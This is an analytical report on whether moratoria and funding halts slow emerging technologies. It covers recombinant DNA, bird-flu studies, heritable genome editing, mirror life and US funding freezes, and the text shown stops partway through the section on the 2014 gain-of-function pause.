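# Do calls to halt a technology slow it down or speed it up?

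## What counts as a halt, and how to tell whether it slowed anything

Since the 1970s, scientists, legislators and campaigners have tried many times to stop work on technologies they thought dangerous or wrong. In biotechnology, they have sought to halt recombinant DNA research (which joins DNA from different organisms in the laboratory and is the basis of genetic engineering), research on human embryos and the stem cells taken from them, genetically modified crops, human cloning, "gain-of-function" experiments that may make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, and heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. In the 2020s, campaigners and some researchers began to call for a pause in artificial intelligence. This report uses "halt" for all these attempts, whether they target research or use, and whether they are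 meant to be temporary or permanent.

Supporters of a halt usually say that it gives people time to find out how large the risks are and to write rules before the work spreads. Critics answer that halts backfire. They say that the work moves to another country or a private laboratory, the warning itself draws interest to the technology, newcomers take it up because others have stepped aside, and everybody hurries once the halt ends. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on restraint in AI, describes a common version of this argument, that developers who delay would only leave the field to less scrupulous ones.

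Other critics fear instead that a halt would slow research too much. Andrea Crisanti, a parasitologist at Imperial College London who develops genetically altered mosquitoes against malaria, worried in 2016 that a moratorium on the technique would make research harder, scare away funders and prevent field tests, according to Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting*. Crisanti and the critics who expect halts to backfire both oppose them, but their predictions about the same halt contradict each other.

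### Forms and purposes

Halts differ first in how they are enforced. In a voluntary moratorium, researchers or firms agree to stop, and little except their colleagues' opinion holds them to it. A funding restriction withholds public money from some kinds of work but leaves the work legal for anyone with other funding. A legislated ban prohibits the work through a statute, regulation or court order and carries penalties.

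People use the word "moratorium" loosely for all three. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, Cook-Deegan distinguished a real pause from "a ban I don't want to call a ban". Congress's limits on embryo research were formally temporary because they were part of funding laws that expire. Cook-Deegan thought legislators intended a permanent ban on federal funding, knowing that the same research would continue with private money.

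*Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016), which compares twelve historical cases, five of them in science and technology, uses a stricter definition. It defines a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. Drafters have to settle what the moratorium covers, who adopts it, whom it binds and what ends it, which may be a date, an outside event or a vote. Scope is hard to set because wording that is too broad stops valuable research that nobody meant to stop, while scientists develop methods that fall outside wording that is too narrow, as happened with some laws on cloning.

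Herzog and Parson also sorted moratoria by purpose. A risk-management moratorium suspends an activity that looks seriously dangerous but is poorly understood, so that people can assess and control the dangers. The scientists involved may join it or even start it, sometimes because they share the worry and sometimes because they would rather write the rules than leave that to outsiders. A principled-conflict moratorium arises where opponents think the activity is wrong whatever its risks, so no safety study will satisfy them. Herzog and Parson conjecture that the people doing the work never support this kind. In a bargaining moratorium, the parties understand their own interests fairly well and suspend a tempting act, such as testing nuclear weapons, while they negotiate.

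Recombinant DNA and pathogen research are clear cases of risk management, and fetal research is the only pure case of principled conflict among the twelve. Cloning mixes those two motives, and European resistance to modified crops mixes risk management with bargaining. A halt's purpose affects how to judge it, because supporters of a risk-management moratorium accept delay in order to assess the risk, while principled opponents see delay as a gain in itself.

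The table lists the main biotechnology episodes, mostly as Herzog and Parson and Cook-Deegan describe them.

| Episode | Date | Form | Whom it bound | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1974–75 | Voluntary moratorium | Scientists worldwide, by request | A conference at Asilomar replaced it with safety rules |
| Fetal research, US | 1974–75 | Funding restriction | Federally funded researchers | New regulations let most of the work continue |
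| Embryo and in vitro fertilisation research, US | 1980–93 | Funding restriction | Federally funded researchers | Congress lifted it |
| Research that destroys embryos, US | 1996 on | Funding restriction | Federally funded researchers | No end; Congress keeps renewing it |
| New embryonic stem-cell lines, US | 2001–09 | Funding restriction | Federally funded researchers | President Obama opened funding to new lines |
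| Human cloning, US | 1997 on | Funding restriction and voluntary moratorium | Federally funded researchers; firms and societies that joined | Congress passed no general ban; several states restricted it |
| Bird-flu transmission studies | 2012–13 | Voluntary moratorium | 39 leading influenza researchers and their laboratories | The researchers resumed where countries had approved guidelines |
| Gain-of-function research, US | 2014–17 | Funding restriction | Federally funded work on influenza, SARS and MERS | The government lifted it and adopted a review process |
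| Modified crop approvals, EU | 1999–2004 | Legislated ban in effect | Firms seeking approval | Approvals resumed under new rules; some national bans stayed |
| Heritable genetic changes, US | Mid-1980s on | Funding restriction | Institutions under federal research guidelines | No end; Congress added a separate bar in 2015 |
| Heritable genetic changes, Germany | 1991 on | Legislated ban | Everyone in Germany | Still in force |

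Seven of the eleven rows are American funding restrictions, one of them paired with a voluntary moratorium. No row is a legally binding worldwide ban. Most of what we can learn from past halts in biotechnology is therefore about partial halts, which left much of the world's work unaffected from the start.

### A simple account of net delay

The question "did it slow the technology down?" runs several smaller questions together. The formula below is this reference's own illustration, a way to keep them apart, and nobody has fitted it to data:

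**net delay = T × [s·c·(1 − d) − e] − k**

Net delay is how much later a technology reaches a given point, anywhere in the world, than it would have without the halt. A negative figure means that the halt sped it up. The letters stand for these quantities:

- T is the length of the halt in years.
- s is the share of the world's effort that the halt covers.
- c is compliance, the share of the covered work that actually stops.
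- d is displacement, the share of the stopped work that continues in another country, state, institution or technical form.
- e is entry, the new effort that the halt, or the call for it, draws in, as a share of the world's effort.
- k is catch-up, the time that faster progress wins back after the halt ends.

Suppose a two-year halt covers 40% of the world's effort, nine-tenths of the covered researchers comply, and half of what they stop reappears elsewhere. The halt then removes 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 18%, of the world's effort. If newcomers add 5%, the net reduction is 13%. Over two years, that is a delay of 0.26 years, or a little more than three months, assuming nobody catches up afterwards.

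A two-year halt with excellent compliance delays the technology by about three months. Even with perfect compliance, no displacement and no entry, the delay could not exceed T × s, which is 0.8 years here, because the halt never covered 60% of the effort. If 80% of the stopped work is displaced rather than 50%, the delay falls to 0.044 years, or about sixteen days. If newcomers add more than 18% of the world's effort, the halt speeds the technology up. Catch-up can do the same without newcomers, if returning researchers make up more time than they lost.

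Publicity has no separate letter because it acts through entry, e. The formula also covers a call that everyone ignores. Compliance is then zero, so the first term vanishes and only entry remains. If the call attracts newcomers, it speeds the work up even though no halt took place. If it frightens funders away, as Crisanti feared, e is negative and the call alone causes delay. When there is no halt, T has to stand for how long the call has an influence.

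The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, though the 40% under the halt might include the two laboratories closest to success, or neither of them. It also assumes that effort turns into progress at a steady rate. In practice, a halt may cause almost no delay if the field is already waiting years for a missing tool, or if it stops only five of ten groups racing for the same result. The formula also leaves out what people do after the halt ends. In the worked example, newcomers who stay and supply 5% of the world's effort would cancel the entire 0.26 years of delay in a little over five years, while young scientists who leave the field for good would add to the delay.

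### The missing comparison

It is hard to tell whether a halt slowed a technology, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the halt. Researchers call that unobserved outcome the counterfactual, and most arguments about halts are about what it would have looked like. If a field publishes more papers in the year after a halt than in the year before, the halt may still have slowed it, since the field might have grown faster otherwise.

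The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that the halt affected with the change in a similar group that it didn't. Suppose two countries each publish 100 papers a year on some technique. One imposes a halt, and its output then rises to 110, while the other country's rises to 130. A before-and-after comparison shows growth of 10 papers and no sign of harm. Difference-in-differences uses the other country's growth of 30 to estimate what would have happened without the halt, which gives a loss of 20.

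That estimate assumes that the two countries would have moved in parallel. It can also be distorted if the halt moves work abroad. Suppose that each country would have published 120 papers without the halt, but ten of the second country's extra papers came from researchers who had left the first, so the totals were 110 and 130. The first country lost ten papers and the method gives a loss of twenty, yet the worldwide total is still 240. A well-made national study can thus find a large effect where net delay is zero. Such studies are good evidence on whether a halt slowed work where it applied, but estimating its worldwide effect also requires finding out where the work went.

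Timing can also mislead, because people call for a halt when a technology has just begun to work, which is also when it would grow fastest without any such call. This happened with gene drives, genetic elements that pass to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring and so can spread an alteration through a whole wild population, at least in species that breed quickly. According to Scientific American, they were largely theoretical in 2014. Within two years researchers had tested versions based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR in yeast, fruit flies and mosquitoes, and by December 2016 campaigners were calling for a freeze. Growth in gene-drive research after 2016 would be weak evidence that the campaign had increased interest, because the research was already growing before it.

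### The halts that nobody remembers

Famous halts are not a random sample, so even a perfect study of each one would give a biased picture. Some of that bias makes restraint look weaker than it is, because people remember failures of arms control better than technologies that nobody built, according to an essay on Verfassungsblog. The essay's list of abandoned projects includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. But motives are hard to establish, according to the same essay, and some of these projects were dropped because they seemed unworkable or too expensive. Projects that ended for those reasons are poor evidence that a deliberate halt can succeed.

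There is also a bias in the other direction, because scientists and governments adopt halts where agreement is easiest, often where the people doing the work already half want one. Compliance with adopted halts may therefore be a poor guide to compliance with a halt that its targets would have fought. Calls that governments refuse are mostly missing from the record, although they too can attract attention or scare off funders.

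Gene drives are a useful corrective because the refusals to halt them are documented. In December 2016, governments met in Cancún under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty with nearly 200 members that the United States has not joined. Environmental groups asked them to freeze field trials and some laboratory research. The governments declined, and their final agreement only urged caution in field tests and supported better risk assessment.

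The groups tried again at the next meeting, in Egypt in November 2018. Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives* (2018) reports that more than 100 researchers, Britain's Royal Society and the African Union argued against restrictive wording, and that the meeting, at the urging of African states, rejected language resembling a moratorium. The adopted text, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology*, recognises that research and analysis are needed before anyone considers releasing such organisms. It also asks for the consent or involvement of affected indigenous peoples and local communities, "where appropriate".

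Campaigners hailed the decision as a landmark, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2018), although it looks like a defeat for them. Jim Thomas of the ETC Group, an environmental organisation, told *Nature* that it was no formal moratorium "but it gets pretty close" (quoted by Grens in *The Scientist*). The same text could therefore be classed as a refused call or a partial halt. The treaty's members have since stayed with risk assessment. Under its biosafety protocol, they have welcomed voluntary guidance on assessing gene-drive organisms case by case, and the October 2026 conference in Yerevan took further decisions on synthetic biology and the risks of modified organisms (Convention on Biological Diversity, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature*, 2026).

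The closest vote came in another body, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). It has more than 1,500 members, including 92 states and well over a thousand non-governmental organisations, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025). At its congress in Abu Dhabi, IUCN voted on Motion 133, which called for a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. The wording in IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025) expressly covered gene drives.

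Motion 133 failed, as IUCN's *8th Sitting vote results* (2025) show. GMWatch, a campaign site that favoured it, puts the margin at one vote. Revive & Restore, which develops biotechnology for conservation and opposed the motion, also describes the defeat as narrow in *Innovation Wins* (2025), and adds that 88% voted for a rival policy of judging each use on its merits. If GMWatch is right about the margin, a single vote kept the motion off future lists of moratoria, though the work, the risks and the people would have been the same had it passed.

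It is unclear how these refusals affected the pace of gene-drive research. Target Malaria, the project Crisanti belongs to, had attracted tens of millions of dollars by 2016 and hoped to start field trials in Africa as early as 2024. A later start would not by itself show that the campaign caused the delay, since the biology might prove harder than hoped, or national regulators might ask for more than the project expected.

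The gene-drive dispute also shows how easily a debate about whether a halt slows a technology becomes one about whether the halt is a good idea. Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opposed the 2016 moratorium because it would have held back the research that could show whether a gene drive can stay within one area. Dana Perls of Friends of the Earth wanted a pause so that safeguards could come first. Both assumed that a halt would slow the work, but they disagreed about which work it would slow and whether the world would be safer for it. Measuring the net delay can't settle that disagreement. Even if both sides agreed that a halt caused a two-year delay, someone waiting for malaria control would consider it a loss, and someone who fears an irreversible release would consider it a success.

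## When scientists obey a voluntary halt

Biologists have called for several voluntary moratoria since 1974. As far as anybody knows, researchers fully obeyed two of them, on recombinant DNA and on bird flu. In a third case, one team secretly carried out heritable genome editing, which leading scientists had asked everyone not to do. The newest case concerns "mirror life", which nobody can make yet, so compliance hasn't been tested.

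### Recombinant DNA

The recombinant DNA moratorium grew out of an argument over one experiment. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and one of her instructors, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed and argued back, but several colleagues shared Pollack's worry, and he postponed the experiment. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a history written for a research institute concerned with risks from AI, describes the episode as an early example of informal pressure working in science.

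By 1973 a new method had made such experiments far easier. Berg later said that a high-school class could have done them. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) described the method at a conference that June, and the participants voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that in July 1974 the committee asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange, or to other viral DNA. Researchers who wanted to put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria were asked only to "carefully weigh" the idea first.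 The committee also proposed an international meeting early in 1975, so everyone could see roughly when the wait would end.

Grace notes that Berg's committee kept the list short partly to improve the chance that others would accept it. In terms of the net-delay formula, the committee accepted narrow coverage in return for high compliance.

Compliance seems to have been very high. Grace concludes that scientists universally observed the moratorium, though she relies on later accounts by two of its organisers, Berg and Maxine Singer. Cook-Deegan also knew of no violations. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a hidden breach is possible, but a scientist would have gained very little from one. Scientists earn credit by being first to publish, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach. There is also some direct evidence that work stopped. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist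 in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum promising to drop plasmid experiments he had already begun and arguing that the restrictions should go further.

Grace offers several reasons for the high compliance. The field was small, which the astronomer Martin Rees thought made consensus easier. Journals and the National Academy lent the request their prestige. Many scientists feared that politicians would restrict them if they didn't restrain themselves. Two other influences she discusses came too late to explain the moratorium. Scientists heard an alarming talk about legal liability only on the last evening of the 1975 meeting, and funders enforced only the rules that followed the moratorium.

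The meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 people came, some 60 of them from outside the United States. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote because they expected to lose it. When Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, asked for one anyway, an overwhelming majority agreed to resume work with safeguards. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 letter but since changed his mind; Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate; and Stanley Cohen, Boyer's partner in developing the new method.

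Cohen later said that people who disagreed had been afraid to speak, and Boyer called the week disgusting. If Cohen was right, the vote overstated how far the scientists agreed, but they may still have complied as fully as the organisers believed. Some scientists who thought the dangers imaginary obeyed anyway, which makes the compliance more impressive. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School said publicly that the dangers were imaginary, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months while investigators looked into an alleged breach. They found missing paperwork but no forbidden experiments, and Cook-Deegan concludes that Thomas had also kept to the voluntary moratorium.

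The halt had lasted a little over seven months. The day after it ended, a new NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, and full guidelines followed in June 1976. They required stricter containment for riskier experiments and barred a few experiments altogether. Fredrickson, director of NIH during much of this period, dates the first substantial relaxation to the end of 1978. Watson recalled waiting a couple of years before he could do the work he wanted. This is one opponent's memory, but if it is roughly right, the rules that replaced the moratorium delayed him longer than the moratorium did.

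### The 1977 breach

The first known violation came under those later rules, when a laboratory could lose its grants for breaking them. Researchers at UCSF were racing other laboratories to clone the rat insulin gene, that is, to isolate it and have bacteria copy it. According to Cook-Deegan, the NIH committee provisionally approved a convenient new plasmid called pBR322 in January 1977, but nobody could use it until the director of NIH had certified it. Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, heard the news through two telephone calls. He apparently took "approved" to mean "allowed", and he used the plasmid for the insulin gene before it was certified. Peter Seeburg, another young researcher at UCSF, did the same with the gene for rat growth hormone.

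Ullrich learned of the mistake at a laboratory meeting on 4 February. He kept the bacteria, confirmed on 2 March that they carried the insulin gene, and destroyed them on 19 March. He then repeated the work with another plasmid, which NIH certified in April, and his superiors announced the result at a press conference in May without mentioning the first attempt. *Science* exposed the breach on 30 September. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that suspicious competitors were already asking how the group had finished so fast under such strict rules, when a Harvard team was taking much longer over similar experiments.

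The forbidden plasmid was safer than the permitted one, so the breach put nobody in danger, and NIH certified the plasmid in July. But the case shows that scientists do not always obey. When the prize was large and the rule unclear, two researchers in one department broke it within weeks, and the public found out only after half a year. Congress was debating legislation on recombinant DNA in the spring of 1977, and Cook-Deegan thinks that news of a violation might have led to harsher laws. The prospect of legislation helps to explain why scientists had obeyed earlier, and it might also explain why they kept quiet about the breach.

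### Bird flu

The bird-flu pause of 2012 involved even fewer people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had studied how the H5N1 virus might become able to spread between mammals. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked journals to leave out key parts of both papers for fear of misuse. The next month, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such studies.

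The moratorium on modified H5N1 research lasted a year. Forty researchers signed the letter that ended it on 23 January 2013, according to CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). No breach came to light, although here too nobody was checking systematically. The researchers asked to stop were largely the ones who had called for the pause, so they could hardly claim not to have known its terms. They worked in a few countries, and NIH funded many of the studies, including the two that had started the dispute. A researcher who broke the pause would have risked the goodwill of colleagues and of the field's main funder.

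They also gave up less than it might seem, because the pause stopped new experiments but not publication. The advisory board reversed its advice in March 2012, though six of its 18 members still opposed printing some details of Fouchier's work, and both papers had appeared in full by June. The two leading teams therefore kept the credit for their discoveries, and neither risked losing the next discovery to rivals as long as those rivals were also waiting.

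The researchers had set no criteria for resuming work. When the 60 days ran out they extended the pause, and after a year they declared that it had met its aims in some countries and nearly met them in others. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision to resume "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits. An editorial in *Nature* acknowledged that such an assessment was still missing, but said the year had brought better explanations of safety precautions and closer scrutiny of the claimed health benefits. Researchers can join a halt more easily if they decide for themselves when it has succeeded, but outsiders then have less reason to trust their decision to end it.

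The halt also ended unevenly. The researchers had all stopped together, but when they could resume depended on where they worked and who funded them. The Netherlands was ready for the work to resume, and the researchers believed China was too, while Japan and the United States were still reviewing their policies. Fouchier said that the group had not waited for the United States because nobody knew how long its review would take. He planned to restart the research that NIH did not fund within weeks, while Kawaoka had to wait for US agencies to finish their guidelines. In 2014 the US government went further and paused its funding for a wider class of pathogen experiments.

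### Heritable genome editing

One scientist defied prominent public calls for restraint in heritable genome editing. By 2015 CRISPR had made altering DNA cheap and fairly simple. That March, one group of researchers wrote in *Nature* that scientists should not edit human embryos for now, even in the laboratory. Another group, which included Berg and his fellow Asilomar organiser David Baltimore, discouraged only attempts to produce genetically edited children, writing in *Science*.

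In December 2015 American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit in Washington. Its organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start pregnancies until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. They didn't oppose laboratory research or call their position a moratorium. In February 2017 the US National Academies published criteria under which clinical trials might become acceptable. The editing would have to address a serious disease and have no reasonable alternative, and regulators would have to supervise closely.

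He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, was already planning to go ahead. In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, journalists revealed that his team had edited embryos and that twin girls had been born. He Jiankui had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, in embryos from couples in which the father carried the virus. A third child was born the following year. Several scientists abroad had known something of the plan. Some advised against it, but none told the public.

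He Jiankui pointed to the 2017 criteria as support for what he had done. The organisers of the 2015 summit had not named a person or body to decide when the safety questions were settled, or explained how anyone would recognise a broad consensus. The 2017 criteria then changed the position from "not yet" to one where the work might be allowed if certain conditions were met. A researcher who badly wanted to be first could decide for himself that he had met each condition.

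Even so, vague wording cannot explain much of the breach. The criteria required that there be no alternative, but clinics already had reliable ways for a man with HIV to father a child without infecting it, so the requirement was not met on any ordinary reading. The criteria also required close supervision, and He Jiankui worked in secret. A Chinese court later found that his team had forged ethics documents, which would have been unnecessary if he had believed that reviewers would agree with him. China's rules were also clear on the main point. Health ministry standards from 2003 barred fertility clinics from altering the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy. The weakness was in enforcement. China had not yet made implanting edited embryos a specific crime, as it later did, so the court had to convict him of practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 it sentenced him to three years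 in prison and a fine of three million yuan.

An older case supports the same conclusion. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into the blood cells of two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. The change was not heritable, but American rules covered it and clearly required him to get permission. He treated both patients while his university's review committee was still considering his proposal, and the committee refused permission the day after the second treatment. Cook-Deegan reports that Cline had promised the Israeli hospital and both patients not to use recombinant DNA, and that he denied the experiments when an NIH ethicist telephoned him about rumours. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department.

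Unclear rules explain Ullrich's breach better than the others, and he destroyed the bacteria once the rule was clear to everyone. Cline and He Jiankui both hid what they were doing, and clearer wording would probably not have stopped either of them. It might have mattered more to the people around them, because a colleague who hears about a plan can report it more easily if it plainly breaks a rule than if it only seems premature.

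Flexible wording has advantages too. The NIH committee on recombinant DNA said only that it would "not at present" consider proposals for heritable changes in humans. Cook-Deegan admired the phrase because the committee could drop it when a good medical case arose, whereas Germany would have to amend its ban in parliament.

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries proposed in *Nature* that governments pledge not to let anyone start a pregnancy with an edited embryo for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, each country could decide for itself, provided that it gave public notice and consulted widely first. Laboratory research would continue. The proposal defined what should stop, and for how long, much more precisely than the 2015 statement had, but it still relied on countries to keep their word.

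Whether the 2015 calls failed depends on how failure is measured. Many laboratories could edit an embryo, but only one team is known to have started pregnancies, so the rate of compliance was very high. But the people who called for restraint wanted no edited children to be born, and a single defector was enough to defeat that aim. By contrast, one rogue experiment would have embarrassed Berg's committee but would not have ended the pause for everyone else.

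### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but natural life almost always uses only one form of each. Mirror life would be built entirely from the opposite forms. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains the fear that mirror bacteria might spread through people, animals, plants and the environment with little to stop them, because immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria have evolved to recognise ordinary molecules.

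In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not be exceptionally dangerous. Several scientists who now oppose mirror bacteria once tried to make them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and mirror bacteria have opponents in China as well as in the United States and Europe. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal after another meeting at Asilomar. Researchers writing for Think Global Health reported that, to the best of their knowledge, all work aimed at making mirror bacteria had stopped.

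Several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). Britain's main public funder has only added mirror biology to its list of research with a potential for misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers judged the danger from self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" but the risk from separate mirror molecules low, according to the United Nations University (UNU). Yet no major scientific body had declared a formal moratorium by February 2026, and that July the biosecurity researcher Paul-Enguerrand Fady was still urging one as a sensible first step in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. Mirror organisms were still hypothetical in November 2026, according to *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life'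 Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026).

A halt may be easier to accept before anybody can do the work. Researchers asked not to create mirror life are giving up very little. Estimates put it at least ten years away, and perhaps thirty. No company depends on it, and the main suggested benefit, cheaper production of mirror molecules for medicines, does not require a living organism, because chemists can already make such molecules by other means. Berg's committee asked more of its colleagues, who had to set aside experiments they could have done that week.

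But the early warning about mirror life had little effect until somebody studied the risks in detail and the findings persuaded some of the people trying to create it. Scientists first warned about it in 1992, and funders still supported the research. As late as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European public bodies also paid for related work. According to WHO, nobody had carried out a thorough risk assessment until recently, when building such an organism began to look possible.

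A second difficulty is where to draw the line. Everybody can agree not to take the final step while it is out of reach, but the earlier steps are useful in their own right, and people are already taking them. Scientists disagree most about a mirror ribosome, the structure that would let a mirror cell build its own proteins. Some want to rule it out, while others think it would be a valuable tool outside a cell. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of one of the warnings whose own company works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the line should not lie just before the worst outcome, since even a small breach would then put the world at risk. But the further back the line goes, the more valuable work scientists have to give up to obey the halt.

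Some scientists doubt the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, argues that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. Fady's organisation is offering grants for experiments that could settle these questions without making anything close to a mirror bacterium. If the results are reassuring, the consensus may weaken just as making mirror bacteria becomes feasible.

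The apparent compliance so far is little evidence of how well the halt would hold, because nobody has yet had to watch a rival get ahead or give up a result within reach. The projects that ended did reduce the effort going into mirror life, which may delay it by some unknown amount.

### What the cases have in common

In both the recombinant DNA and bird-flu moratoria, leading researchers in the field asked for the halt themselves. They stopped only a few experiments, so people could work on something else in the meantime, and they expected the wait to be short. The fields were small enough for colleagues to notice who was doing what, and restrictions imposed by governments or funders were a less attractive alternative to self-restraint. Insiders also lead the call to halt work on mirror life, and its target is narrow, but the wait is not expected to be short.

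The halt on heritable editing had no fixed end date, and it involved fertility doctors and their patients as well as a circle of molecular biologists. Heritable editing also offered one person the chance to become famous by being first. But scientists in the 1970s had that chance too, and the new DNA techniques of that time were also easy to use, so neither fame nor ease of use can be the whole explanation.

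Journalists exposed all three breaches, by Ullrich, Cline and He Jiankui, within months, after other scientists had learned of the experiments or begun to talk about them. This record makes it somewhat more believable that nobody broke the 1974 moratorium, since historians and rivals have had half a century to find a violation. It is less reassuring for anyone who needs to catch a breach before it does harm.

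Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. One is still untested, and in the two clear successes the favourable conditions occurred together, so it is unclear whether a small field would have obeyed without the threat of legislation, or whether a large field would have obeyed with it. Rees suspected that scientists would find it harder to reach such an agreement today because competition and commercial pressure have grown. Cook-Deegan thought that even in the 1970s researchers would have broken the rules more often if the rules had been more burdensome or less flexible. The two halts that scientists clearly obeyed lasted seven months and a year, and neither covered a whole field.

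## Halts enforced through public funding

A voluntary halt depends on researchers' goodwill, but a funder can enforce a halt by defining what it will no longer pay for. Grantees then drop that work or lose their funding. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, notes that the US executive branch cannot control research that private parties both fund and conduct unless a statute gives it that power. It can restrict its own spending much more easily, which probably explains why so many American halts take this form.

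### Embryos and fetal tissue

Federal support for research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, ended in 1980 because the board that had to review it no longer existed. Regulations from the 1970s let the government fund such research only after an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. The board found some IVF research acceptable and proposed rules for it, but the responsible cabinet secretary never accepted them. Officials then gave the board's budget to a new presidential commission on bioethics and let the board lapse. The review requirement remained, as Cook-Deegan explains, so nobody could get a federal grant for IVF research.

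In 1985 Congress restricted fetal research while a new congressional ethics committee considered the matter. The committee operated for eight months and lost its funding in 1989 without issuing a report. The restriction stayed in place until 1993.

In 1988, NIH asked to fund experiments transplanting fetal tissue into adults with Parkinson's disease. Robert Windom, the assistant secretary for health, suspended funding for such transplants until a panel had answered ten questions, the most contentious of which concerned the link to abortion. NIH's advisory committee accepted the panel's recommendations, but the health secretary rejected the use of tissue from elective abortions. This freeze also lasted until 1993, after President Clinton had taken office.

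IVF research continued in private centres, which paid for it with clinic fees, donations and other non-federal money. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, concluded that the government had given up its most direct way to steer embryo research and infertility treatment away from unacceptable practices. Cook-Deegan adds that the government could no longer even monitor the research. In 1997 he reported reliable information that a woman was pregnant after a procedure meant to keep her child from inheriting a disease of the mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy and carry their own DNA. He counted this as a heritable genetic change. NIH's committee was still refusing to consider such changes, but the procedure took place without federal research money.

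Research that nobody did is harder to trace. NIH did not fund the transplants it had asked to fund, and no federal board reviewed IVF proposals for more than a decade. IVF research survived because patients were paying for treatment. Experimental surgery for Parkinson's disease and basic research on how embryos develop had no comparable income, so a funding freeze probably stopped a larger share of that work. Nobody can count the proposals that researchers didn't write because they expected a refusal.

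### The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research

After influenza researchers ended their voluntary pause in January 2013, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, began reviewing certain bird-flu proposals before funding them. Accidents in the summer of 2014 led to a stricter policy. Dozens of employees at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to anthrax, somebody found old vials of smallpox virus in an NIH storage room, and the CDC accidentally shipped a dangerous influenza virus. None of these incidents involved a pathogen that scientists had made more dangerous, but they damaged confidence in laboratories that should have been among the safest in the country.

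In July 2014 about twenty people, most of them academics, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to press for change. Some wanted a moratorium on gain-of-function experiments, while others thought that would be too hostile to research, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*. In a joint statement, they asked scientists to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until the risks and benefits had been properly assessed. The signatories of a rival statement, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that such research was essential and could be done safely. Each statement collected hundreds of signatures.

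On 17 October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the airways. The pause applied to every federal agency, although only HHS had funded the bird-flu studies that started the dispute. An agency head could exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Officials could only ask privately funded researchers to stop.

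The pause affected few projects. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funded most of this research, sent letters to at least 14 institutions about 18 grants or contracts, according to a briefing for Congress, *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014). NIAID had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year alone. Some of the paused projects resumed fairly soon. Christopher Brooke, a virologist at the University of Illinois, told Undark that his grant was on hold for a few months. At least two other projects stayed frozen until the pause ended.

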